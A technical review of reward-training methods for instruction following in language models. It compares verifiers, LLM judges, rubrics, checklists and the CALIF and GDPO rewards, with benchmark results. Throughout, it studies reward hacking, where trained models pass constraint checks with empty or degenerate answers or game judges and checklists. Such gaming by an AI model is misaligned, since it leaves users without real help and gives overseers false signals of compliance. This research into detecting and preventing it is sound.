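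An all-or-nothing reward therefore needs prompts that the model can sometimes satisfy. Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each prompt eight times and kept the prompts for which one to four answers passed. They added constraints to the easy prompts and rewrote the impossible ones. Five rounds of this, and a filter that removed mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks, reduced 21,000 prompts to 3,625 for training.

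During training, the model wrote five answers to each prompt. If it passes a prompt one time in eight, about 49% of these groups of five contain both a pass and a fail. When Guo and colleagues skipped the difficulty filter, the 7-billion-parameter model's final IFEval score was 79.1, compared with 83.7 with the filter.

The complete method raised that model's strict IFEval score from 72.6 to 83.7 and left its average on general tests almost unchanged, at about 67. But an average can hide large changes in individual scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained 1.1 points on average, while its score fell from 67.9 to 58.7 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 83.7 to 79.3 on school mathematics.

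Guo and colleagues found no gain on IFEval from training on a fixed set of answers, which might seem safer than reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning finds exploits by trial and error. They used 64 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model being trained, which scored 72.6 before training. A single round of DPO lowered the score to 71.5, fine-tuning on the passing answers lowered it to 72.1, and eight rounds of DPO left it at 72.6. One reason is that only about 20% of the prompts gave single-round DPO both a passing and a failing answer to compare.

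### What the hacking figures compare

Three figures from *IFDECORATOR* are easy to misread as parts of one experiment.

| Figure | What it measures | Which run |
|---|---|---|
| 65.7% | Highest hack rate during training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with scripts as the only reward and no KL penalty |
| 14.53% → 7.60% | Reduction in hack rate credited to IntentCheck | Guo and colleagues do not name the two runs |
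| 90.0% | IFEval score | IntentCheck removed, model size not stated |

The 65.7% hacking rate is the peak of the script-only run, which lacked the language model's style checks as well as IntentCheck. The drop from 65.7% to 7.6% therefore can't be attributed to IntentCheck alone. The starting figure of 14.53% may come from a run that kept the style checks, or from a different point in training.

Removing IntentCheck increased hacking but raised the IFEval score to 90.0%, higher than the complete method achieved with either the 7-billion-parameter model (83.7%) or the 32-billion-parameter one (87.4%). Some of the extra passes were presumably empty answers, which IFEval counts like any others.

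Without IntentCheck, hack rates were high with or without a KL penalty, but the penalty was probably very weak. The only non-zero coefficient that Guo and colleagues report is 0.005. With that coefficient and a reward of one point, the formula for the best penalised model multiplies the odds of a passing answer by $e^{200}$, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger penalties.

Even a stronger penalty would only preserve the model's original mix of answers that pass the check by doing the task and answers that pass without doing it. This helps little on a hard prompt where the model originally passed mostly by luck or by copying.

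### Whether a judge escapes the tradeoff

Guo and colleagues argue that early stopping and mixed rewards only trade instruction following against general ability and do not remove the cause of the hacking. The Tülu 3 results fit this description, since the mixed reward restored most of the lost win rate but erased most of the gain on IFBench.

IntentCheck differs in principle from adding a quality score to a verifier's score. With a sum, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other, but IntentCheck requires an answer to pass both. Whether this avoids the tradeoff in practice depends on which answers stopped passing when IFEval scores fell below 90.0%. If all of them had been passing without doing the task, the user lost nothing. Settling this would require counting the answers that both pass IFEval and do the task, with and without IntentCheck, and Guo and colleagues do not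 report that count.

The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is also a proxy. Training rewards whatever it accepts, so a model may learn to write answers that the judge accepts but a person would reject. The hack rate would not detect these answers, because the patterns it counts come from exploits of scripts.

Some results suggest this concern is real. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced the hack rate almost as much as the larger one, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's general average fell 2.3 points below its starting level, so a low hack rate can accompany other damage. The most impressive improvement in answer quality was on WildBench, a test of real user requests, where the score rose from 18.3 to 30.7. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave those scores, and it had also supplied the verdicts during training.

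FollowBench, a different test graded by GPT-4o, has constraints on content and style as well as format. The trained 7-billion-parameter model met all the constraints in 56.1% of cases, up from 52.0%. Compliance rose from 60.7% to 73.3% on format constraints but fell from 57.6% to 48.8% on content constraints. The content score seems to come from only 125 prompts, so the drop could be chance, but it is the kind of loss that IntentCheck should prevent.

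IntentCheck also has trouble when a constraint really does conflict with the request. The judge isn't shown the strict constraints and must reject any answer with a missing component, so it may reject a 48-word vaccine explanation as incomplete without knowing why it is so short. If it does, no answer to that prompt can earn a reward. IntentCheck is better suited to constraints like the angle brackets, which take nothing away from the answer, than to tight word limits.

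### Code for some constraints, a reasoning model for others

Many constraints concern tone, audience or content, and code can't check them. Peng and colleagues designed VERIF for prompts that mix these *soft* constraints with *hard* ones that code can check. The judge for the soft constraints is QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before giving a verdict.

The team built about 22,000 training prompts from existing answers. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe constraints that each answer already met, then added those constraints to the original request. A script set the length constraints from the answer's length. Impossible combinations are unlikely because at least one compliant answer should already exist. The prompts have 6.2 constraints on average, and about 78% of the constraints are soft.

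The code gives 1 if the answer meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B scores the soft constraints the same way, and the reward is the average of the two scores. Suppose the vaccine prompt also asks for an explanation that a child could follow. The sound short explanation earns 1. A simple explanation over the length limit and a jargon-filled one under it both earn 0.5, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer one failure to the other.

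Peng and colleagues trained the version of Tülu 3 that had not had preference training, and removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. CFBench, like FollowBench, covers a broad range of constraints.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 63 |
| Code on hard constraints only | 74.7 | 59 |
| QwQ-32B on soft constraints only | 76.2 | 73 |
| QwQ-32B on all constraints | 81.7 | 70 |
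| Code and QwQ-32B together | 84.5 | 72 |

When trained with code checks alone, the model improved on IFEval but ended below its starting score on CFBench, which suggests that it neglected the unrewarded constraints. It also did worse on IFEval than the model trained with both, even though code can check everything in IFEval. Peng and colleagues think this is because the training data had so few hard constraints.

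Training with VERIF raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Peng and colleagues' model from 7.9% to 22.0%, while the win rate of Pyatkin and colleagues' model fell to 21.3%. The two models finished with similar win rates but started from different points. Pyatkin and colleagues began with a model whose answers had already improved a great deal through preference training, whereas Peng and colleagues began with one that hadn't had that training. The released Tülu 3, which had, scored 39.9% in Peng and colleagues' evaluation. The gain from VERIF therefore doesn't show that it would preserve the benefits of earlier preference training.

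VERIF scores constraints, not the request itself. A model asked to explain vaccines could therefore earn full marks by using the right tone and keywords without giving an explanation, unless one of the soft constraints concerns the content. The judge, QwQ-32B, may also be exploitable. Rewards climbed fastest when it was their only source, and Peng and colleagues suggest that a language model may be easier to "fit or hack" than code.

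Guo and colleagues suggest the opposite, that a language model's checks on style are harder to exploit than scripts, because hacking increased slightly when they removed those checks. Neither observation is conclusive. Rewards may climb quickly because soft constraints are easy to meet, and Guo and colleagues designed their trap prompts to catch exploits of scripts.

The quality of the judge affects the final score. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in place of QwQ-32B, the IFEval score was only 76.9. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave higher rewards at the start of training, which suggests that it was lenient, and training with it led to a final score of 77.1. The score rose to 80.0 when Peng and colleagues trained that small model on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts before using it as the judge. They had reason to try a smaller judge because waiting for QwQ-32B took about 80% of each training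 step.

### Rubrics that include the request

A *rubric* breaks the whole prompt into separate yes-or-no criteria, which can cover the request as well as the constraints. For the vaccine prompt, one criterion might be that the answer explains how vaccines work, and another that it has at most 50 words. Neither the full explanation nor the filler would meet both criteria. The judge also sees the word limit, so it has less reason to reject an answer for being short.

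*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds both a test and a training method on this idea. The test has 1,645 conversations. Experts wrote the prompts and up to 20 criteria for each, and kept only prompts on which a model had failed. Some instructions come from earlier in the conversation or from a system prompt. The language model o3-mini judges each criterion separately, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. In late 2025 the best model, GPT-5, passed 77.9% of the time.

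Experts can't write rubrics for every training prompt, so He and colleagues trained one model to generate rubrics from a smaller set of expert examples. They trained a second model to apply the rubrics, using human judgments of whether answers met each criterion, because an ordinary language model applied them less reliably. They found that models can exploit particular criteria, so they added further criteria to the reward to discourage this. Training Llama 4 Maverick with the whole method raised its *AdvancedIF* score by 6.7 points.

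That gain measures how well the model satisfies rubrics, which is also what the training rewarded. Satisfying a rubric for following instructions doesn't guarantee a correct answer. He and colleagues avoided prompts that overlap with other skills such as factual accuracy, so an explanation of vaccines could meet every criterion in such a rubric and still get the biology wrong.

### Checklists compared with reward models

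Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tested a similar idea against reward models. They took 130,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, models of several sizes wrote answers of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct turned the ways an answer could fail into a checklist, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each item.

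The same large model then scored two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every item, from 0 to 100. Where code could check an item, the code's result and the judge's score each counted for half. The overall score is the weighted average

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The higher-scoring answer became the preferred one in a pair for DPO. The team kept only the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on some item.

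One of their examples shows why the judge is needed alongside the code. A prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One answer was a correct translation, and the other was gibberish that mixed several languages. The code gave both answers 100, and so did an AI judge without a checklist. With the checklist, the judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the gibberish 0.

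A weighted average still lets one item make up for another. Suppose the vaccine checklist has two items, and that the judge, being poor at counting, is fairly generous about the limit. These numbers are invented:

| Answer | Explains vaccines | At most 50 words (code and judge averaged) | Equal weights | Weights 100 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full explanation | 95 | 30 | 62.5 | 84.2 |
| B: sound short explanation | 75 | 90 | 82.5 | 77.5 |
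| C: filler | 5 | 90 | 47.5 | 19.2 |

The short explanation wins when the weights are equal, but the overlong one wins if the checklist gives the length limit a weight of only 20. The request and the constraint still trade off against each other, and a language model sets the weights separately for each prompt.

For the comparison, Viswanathan and colleagues used the same prompts, starting model and training method (DPO), but changed how they scored and selected the pairs. The FollowBench column gives the share of prompts for which the model met every constraint.

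| Source of the scores | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | FollowBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 75.8 | 69.5 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 37.6 |
| AI judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

The Skywork reward model produced by far the best win rate and the lowest strict IFEval score, which is good evidence that the source of preferences affects what a model gives up. This reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, also did little better than guessing when an answer broke a single constraint. Some of its advantage on AlpacaEval came from longer answers, since correcting for length shrinks the gain from 11.3 points to 5.3.

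The Skywork-trained model did slightly better than before on the loose score, which forgives extra opening lines and bold markers. The damage therefore seems to have come more from friendly openings or formatting that broke constraints than from ignoring constraints in the body of the answer. Checklists raised the loose score by 2.3 points but the strict score by only 0.1, so their clearest benefit was on FollowBench, where compliance with content constraints rose from 60.0% to 66.4%. Training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%.

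The way the team wrote the checklists also affected the results. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct extracted the items from the prompt alone, without seeing answers that might fail, the strict IFEval score fell to 69.5.

Models can also exploit checklists. In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer when the user wanted the answer itself. An overview can mention every checklist item without providing any of them. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding a maximum-weight item to every checklist to check whether the answer addresses the request directly, stays on topic, and suits the context.

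The exploit appeared even though DPO trains the model on a fixed set of answers that it wrote before training. Reinforcement learning with GRPO scores new answers throughout training, so the model has many more chances to learn which answers the judge will accept. Viswanathan and colleagues did not test their checklists with GRPO, so it is unclear whether the extra item would be enough to prevent the exploit there.

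## Released models before and after constraint training

The empty answers in the previous section came from small models in experiments. Yoon and colleagues looked for the same problem in released models, then reproduced it in controlled training and designed a reward to prevent it.

### Compliance and quality across released models

Current frontier models answered the 300 prompts in IFBench, which tests unfamiliar checkable constraints. Each model's constraint satisfaction was the share of prompts on which its answer passed under loose scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated the quality of every answer from 1 to 10 as a response to the request, ignoring the constraints. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality.

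To check whether the compliant models were simply worse at the requests, Yoon and colleagues also gave models the same requests without constraints. All the models scored highly. Adding the constraints lowered quality, and the biggest drops were in the models that complied most.

Without a constraint, one answer by the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro had an average rating of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00. An explanation can include exactly five numbers, so the constraint did not require a worse answer.

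The correlation across models is weaker evidence than this example. Suppose every model's answers score 9 when it ignores a constraint and 7 when it complies as well as possible. A model that complies on 40% of prompts averages 8.2, and one that complies on 80% averages 7.4, although neither has written a bad answer. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if no model had learned to exploit a verifier.

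Yoon and colleagues point to DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as models that had reinforcement learning for instruction following and combine high satisfaction with low quality. It is hard to tell from the developers' reports whether verifiers caused this. DeepSeek (2026) used fine-tuning and then GRPO to train separate expert models for instruction following, mathematics, coding and other areas. It then trained one final model to match the predictions of more than ten experts on text the final model had written. DeepSeek describes rule-based verifiers as the usual reward for tasks that are easy to check. For harder tasks, it used a language model that scores answers against rubrics. Instruction following includes both kinds of task, so the instruction-following expert could have learned from either reward.

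NVIDIA reports that Nemotron's IFBench score rose from 62.3 after fine-tuning to 78.4 after reinforcement learning on a broad mixture of tasks, and to 81.7 after two rounds of learning from specialised teachers. Most of that gain came before Nemotron learned from the instruction-following teacher, which had been trained partly on preference data. If Nemotron's answers to constrained prompts are still poor, the preference data was not enough to fix them, though they might have been worse without it.

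### What changed between the Olmo 3 checkpoints

The Olmo 3 models provide better evidence because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released checkpoints from each stage of training. Yoon and colleagues compared three models after DPO with the same models after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, constraint satisfaction rose and quality fell.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports benchmark scores for every training stage. The Think models reason before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. AlpacaEval 2 has no added constraints, and the scores given here use its correction for answer length.

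| Model | IFBench: fine-tuned → DPO → RL | AlpacaEval 2: fine-tuned → DPO → RL |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 |
| 32B Think (3.0) | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 |
| 32B Think (3.1, longer RL) | 37.0 → 34.4 → 68.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 |
| 7B Instruct | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 |
| 32B Instruct (3.1) | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |

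DPO raised the AlpacaEval score every time, by as much as 27.5 points. It changed IFBench scores only a little, lowering them in the Think models and raising them in the Instruct models. Each pair in the Think models' DPO data ranked an answer from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, above one from a very weak model, Qwen3 0.6B, so the data did not record anyone's preferences.

Reinforcement learning raised IFBench scores in every row and lowered AlpacaEval scores in all but one. But only part of that training used checkable constraints. For the Think models, about 29% of the 104,869 prompts had them, 29% were mathematics problems, 22% coding problems and 20% general chat. A language model judged the chat answers. Answers to constrained prompts earned a reward of 1 if they met every constraint and 0 otherwise.

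The training rewarded quality on the chat prompts and compliance on the constrained ones, so an empty answer to a constrained prompt earned the full reward if it passed the check. The training also had no KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues write that removing it did not cause over-optimisation, but AlpacaEval would not detect a problem that appears only on constrained prompts.

Their own comparison shows that the mixture protected ordinary answers. When they trained the fine-tuned 7B Think model on IFEval-type constraints alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. With the full mixture, it reached a similar IFEval score and kept a high AlpacaEval score. They credit the judge's reward on chat prompts for this. That explanation fits with Yoon and colleagues' finding on IFBench that a judge scoring only chat answers can preserve the model's chat style while its answers to constrained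 prompts get worse.

The longer run of the 32B Think model is the cleanest comparison in the table. The team released version 3.0 after 750 steps, then continued on the same data to 2,300 steps for version 3.1. IFBench rose by 20.5 points, while AlpacaEval fell by 5.1, returning to its score before DPO. AlpacaEval scores vary by about 1.2 points from run to run, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. Mathematics scores also rose, which suggests the model had not become less capable overall. But the extra steps included more mathematics and code as well as constraints, and these could have changed how the model writes, so isolating the effect of the constraint reward requires training on constraints alone.

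### Training on constraints alone

Yoon and colleagues did this with five configurations of three models: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the Tülu 3 8B checkpoint that Pyatkin and colleagues had used. The 95,373 training prompts each had one to five constraints from IFEval and IFTrain, and the reward was the fraction of constraints that the answer met. Each model wrote eight answers per prompt, and the KL coefficient was 0.001. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only rater of quality in these experiments.

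Average satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, and average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Both changes occurred in all five configurations. This is strong evidence that IF-RLVR caused the drop in quality, because each comparison is between the same model before and after training, and the data and reward concerned only constraints.

It doesn't yet show that the loss was avoidable. A model that starts obeying difficult constraints should write worse answers on average. Yoon and colleagues therefore separated prompts by whether the answer had passed before training:

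- On prompts that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. This figure combines the unavoidable cost of meeting the constraint with any further damage.
- On prompts that it passed both times, quality fell by 1.26 points. The original model had already met these constraints with a better answer, so compliance did not require the decline.

One prompt asks the model to explain a short piece of Python code without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote a compliant three-sentence explanation that scored 7. After IF-RLVR, its entire answer was the word "config", which also complied but scored 1. This is the same change as from B to C in the vaccine example.

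An answer that passes the constraint check only after training can also drop content unnecessarily. Another task is to define four musical forms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model defined all four but omitted the markers. The trained model added the markers but left out the definitions, although the answer could have included both.

IF-RLVR reduced answer quality most on word-level constraints, such as limits on repetition, and made those answers much shorter. The original models had struggled most with these constraints, and training also improved satisfaction of them the most. When a model seldom meets a constraint with a full answer, the few samples that pass may be mostly fragments, which GRPO then reinforces.

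The training also carried over poorly to broader tests of instruction following. Yoon and colleagues used nine measures from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which cover content as well as form. Across the five configurations, IF-RLVR beat the original model in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Six of those 14 came from Qwen3-4B with reasoning, so this training may do less harm to a more capable model that can plan its answer.

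### The term that the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what is missing from the reward. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraint and $y$ an answer. The probability of the answer given both parts of the prompt is

$$p(y \mid x, c) = p(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is most probable. Taking logarithms leaves two terms to maximise:

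$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraint, and the verifier's reward substitutes for it. The second term measures how likely the answer would be if the prompt contained only the request, and IF-RLVR has no reward for this.

When code can check a constraint, $p(c \mid x, y)$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The formula then keeps only the answers a model would give to "explain how vaccines work" that have at most 50 words. This excludes the full explanation (A), which is too long. The sound short explanation (B) and the filler (C) both remain, but B is a far more probable answer to the request.

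The experiments fit this account. Given the request alone, the original Qwen3-1.7B assigned a much lower probability to the answers the model gave after IF-RLVR than to those it gave before. The same happened in the Olmo 3 pairs.

Likelihood is still only a stand-in for quality. A model gives high probability to a typical answer, which may be wrong or dull, and low probability to an unusually good one. The derivation identifies something missing, but it doesn't guarantee that adding more of it improves answers.

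### Why rewarding likelihood produced repetition

The obvious remedy is to add likelihood to the reward. Yoon and colleagues measured it as the average log-probability per token under the original model, given the request alone:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and each term is the log-probability of one token given the request and the text so far. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text. An answer that met at least one constraint received a bonus of $0.1 \times e^{\ell(y)}$ on top of the verifier's reward.

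With this bonus, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Quality dropped from 3.98 to 1.91, even lower than with the verifier alone.

Averaging over tokens helps explain the result. Suppose a 50-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.5, for a total of −75. The model then adds 150 tokens of repeated phrases, which are easy to predict and average −0.1 each. The total falls to −90, but the average rises to −0.45. Bayes' rule uses the total, so the repetition would lower the answer's score, whereas averaging raises it.

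Using the total instead would create the opposite problem, because almost every extra token lowers it. A one-word answer could then outscore a full explanation.

The likelihood bonus was also small, about 0.02 points at the average log-likelihood before training (−1.50) and 0.05 points at the average after training (−0.68). But GRPO can magnify small differences in reward because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. When all the answers to a prompt meet the same constraints, their rewards differ only by the likelihood bonus.

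### A reward with a floor and a ceiling

CALIF, the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a range instead of pushing likelihood as high as possible. Before training, the original model writes two answers for each prompt, one with the constraints included and one to the request alone. The method then scores both given the request alone, which produces a lower bound $\ell_0$ from the constrained answer and an upper bound $\ell_1$ from the unconstrained one. If $V$ is the fraction of constraints that a new answer meets and $\ell$ is its likelihood, the reward is

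$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \text{, or if } V = 0 \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. An answer below the range keeps its reward for compliance but gets no bonus, because it looks less like an answer to the request than what the model wrote before training. An answer above the range gets neither, because it is more predictable than the model's natural reply and may be repetitive. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, no answer gets the bonus, and only the upper bound still applies.

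Suppose B falls within the range and C below it, so their rewards are 1.1 and 1. If the group also contains two overlong explanations with rewards of 0, GRPO gives B an advantage of +1.09 and C an advantage of +0.90, which still strongly encourages the filler. If the group instead contains three copies of B and one of C, the advantages are +0.58 for each B and −1.73 for C. The bonus therefore matters most once the model can already comply, when the verifier alone would give every answer the same score and provide no training signal.

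When every answer in a group passes, the size of the bonus hardly matters, because GRPO rescales the reward differences within the group. This probably explains why CALIF preserved quality at every $\alpha$ that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

Across the five configurations, CALIF raised average satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, while quality rose slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. The trained models also beat the originals in 40 of 45 comparisons on the broader tests. The table shows how parts of the reward affected Qwen3-1.7B.

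| Reward | Satisfaction | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

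Without the lower bound, any answer below the upper bound, even filler, gets the bonus if it meets a constraint. The bonus then no longer favours B over C, and the results were close to those of the verifier alone. Removing the upper bound did less harm, but answers became longer and quality fell.

Each bound comes from a single sampled answer, so an unusual sample could shift it. The results barely changed when Yoon and colleagues estimated the bounds from eight samples or made the range narrower or wider.

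CALIF is likely to work best when a constraint leaves room for natural writing. If a prompt requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet and the original model ignores the rule, that model's ordinary prose sets the lower bound, and any compliant answer will probably be too strange to reach it. Such an answer still earns the verifier's reward, but the bonus cannot help the model find a better compliant answer.

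The method also assumes that the original model answers requests well. If that model's usual explanation of vaccines contains an error, repeating the error may raise an answer's likelihood. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether CALIF would fix answers like the one from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Stronger KL penalties and judge rewards

The KL penalty also keeps a model close to its starting point, so a higher coefficient might have the same effect. Unlike CALIF, the penalty compares the trained and original models on the whole prompt, including the constraint.

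Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the verifier alone and KL coefficients from 0 to 0.05. Stronger penalties preserved more quality but removed most of the gain in satisfaction. At 0.05, quality was back at 3.98, but satisfaction was 23.00, less than a point above its starting value. CALIF reached 28.78 with similar quality. The 5.78-point gap is about 17 of IFBench's 300 prompts, measured on one small model.

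This sweep also shows the limits of the formula for the best penalised model. With a coefficient of 0.05 and a one-point reward, the formula multiplies the odds of a passing answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which would imply near-perfect compliance on the training prompts. But the formula assumes that training runs to completion, and four passes through the data can fall well short of that. IFBench also tests constraints that the model was not trained on.

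CALIF still raised satisfaction and largely preserved quality without a KL penalty, so its benefit does not depend on that penalty.

A judge measures quality more directly. For comparison, Yoon and colleagues used the judge-based bonus described earlier, with either the original model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Each cell shows satisfaction, then quality.

| Starting model | CALIF | Original model as judge | Larger judge |
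|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 29.78 / 5.23 | 28.11 / 4.64 | 26.89 / 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 43.33 / 4.95 | 39.33 / 5.23 | 41.00 / 5.32 |

CALIF had the highest satisfaction for both models, and the larger judge had the highest quality. The judges' advantage in quality may be inflated, since GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers using the same instructions the judges used in training.

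Yoon and colleagues report that CALIF won on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B. Nine of the 11 measures come from the broader instruction-following tests, so the count is weak evidence about the balance between satisfaction and quality on IFBench.

The more practical difference is how much computation each method needs. A judge reward, such as Guo and colleagues' IntentCheck, requires a language model to assess answers throughout training. CALIF needs at most one extra pass per answer through the frozen copy of the original model, which developers already keep for the KL penalty.

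### Whether the judge is only penalising short answers

All the quality scores on IFBench depend on a judge that sees the request but not the constraint. The judge must give a single score for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, where depth means covering the topic "thoroughly, with sufficient detail". It could therefore mark down a 48-word explanation of vaccines for leaving things out, even if the user had asked for that length. Its instructions also tell it to consider how well the answer conforms to the constraints, which it can't see.

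This matters because IF-RLVR made answers much shorter, from 485 tokens to 152 in Qwen3-1.7B. Some of the fall in quality could therefore be due to brevity that the prompt required.

The results with CALIF count against that as the main explanation, because CALIF's answers kept their quality on the same prompts and constraints, with the same judge. This was partly because CALIF left the harder constraints unmet, as its constraint satisfaction was about ten points lower. But on prompts that the model passed both before and after training, quality changed by only +0.01 with CALIF, compared with −1.26 after IF-RLVR. The constraints on those prompts therefore allowed better answers than IF-RLVR produced.

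On newly passed prompts, quality fell by 0.28 with CALIF and 2.05 with IF-RLVR. This comparison is less controlled because the two methods newly passed different prompts, and CALIF's may have been easier. Comparing only the prompts that both methods newly passed would remove that difference, but Yoon and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The direct likelihood bonus produced repetitive answers that were by far the longest and received the lowest ratings, so the judge was not simply rewarding length.

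CALIF also did better when its answers were compared directly with the other method's, winning 1,065 comparisons, tying 213 and losing 222. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the verdict was the same both times. But the judge was again GPT-5.6 Sol, so any bias towards fuller answers could have affected this result too.

ComplexBench is a more independent check. Its Utility score comes from specific questions about whether an answer is useful and factual, with no general rating for depth. IF-RLVR lowered that score in all five configurations, by 6.3 points on average, while CALIF changed it by an average of −0.1. CALIF failed to beat the original model in five comparisons, three of them on Utility, so it seems to preserve usefulness more than improve it.

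The objection therefore probably explains some of the measured loss, especially where a constraint calls for a short answer, but not most of it. The answer "config" fails to explain a piece of code, whichever judge scores it.

CALIF kept only about 43% of IF-RLVR's average improvement in satisfaction, which is harder to interpret. Users lose nothing if the passes it missed were mostly answers like "config", but if many were reasonable attempts at difficult constraints, CALIF lost compliance that users wanted. The 2.05-point drop on newly passed prompts suggests that many of those answers were poor, but an average can't show how many were worth keeping.

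## Correctness and length rewarded together

Several remedies in the earlier cases add a second reward to the verifier's, such as the bonus that Tülu 3 earned when its reward model rated a compliant answer highly. But training on the sum of two rewards doesn't guarantee that both improve. This is easier to study with mathematics problems, where the request is to solve the problem and the constraint is a length limit, because code can check both the final answer and the length without an LLM judge.

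Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, gave models one point for a correct answer and one point for staying within 4,000 tokens. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. The rewards had equal weight, but the model learned the easier length reward first, at the expense of correctness.

### When every answer is wrong

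Suppose a model samples eight answers to a hard problem. All eight are wrong, and four stay within the length limit. Correctness is the same for every answer, so it gives no signal. The total rewards are four ones and four zeros, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.53, and GRPO gives each short answer an advantage of about +0.94 and each long one −0.94. (The standard deviation here divides by seven, following *GDPO*. Dividing by eight would give exactly ±1.)

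Training on this group makes short wrong answers more likely and long ones less likely, even if one of the long ones was close to a solution.

Such groups are common when problems are hard. Liu and colleagues used groups of 16 answers. If a model solves a problem one time in 20, a group of that size contains no correct answer 44% of the time. Answers in these groups usually still vary in length, and a model can shorten an answer just by stopping earlier, whereas solving the problem takes better reasoning.

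Reducing the weight on length doesn't help GRPO here. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which cancels the weight, so the advantages are ±0.94 whether the weight is 1 or 0.25. The weight matters only in groups where correctness also varies.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO also loses information when it adds rewards before normalising them. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt. For one prompt the total rewards are 0 and 1, and for another they are 0 and 2. The second pair contains an answer that is both correct and short, so it should give a stronger signal. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each pair, so both pairs get the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71.

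Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for answer $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight on that reward. The pair with totals of 0 and 1 still gets ±0.71, because only one reward differs, while the pair with totals of 0 and 2 gets ±1.41, because both do. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow as developers add rewards.

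Another group of eight shows how this can help correctness:

| Answers | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before batch rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct but too long | 1 | +0.54 | +0.68 |
| Four wrong but short enough | 1 | +0.54 | +0.40 |
| Two wrong and too long | 0 | −1.62 | −1.48 |

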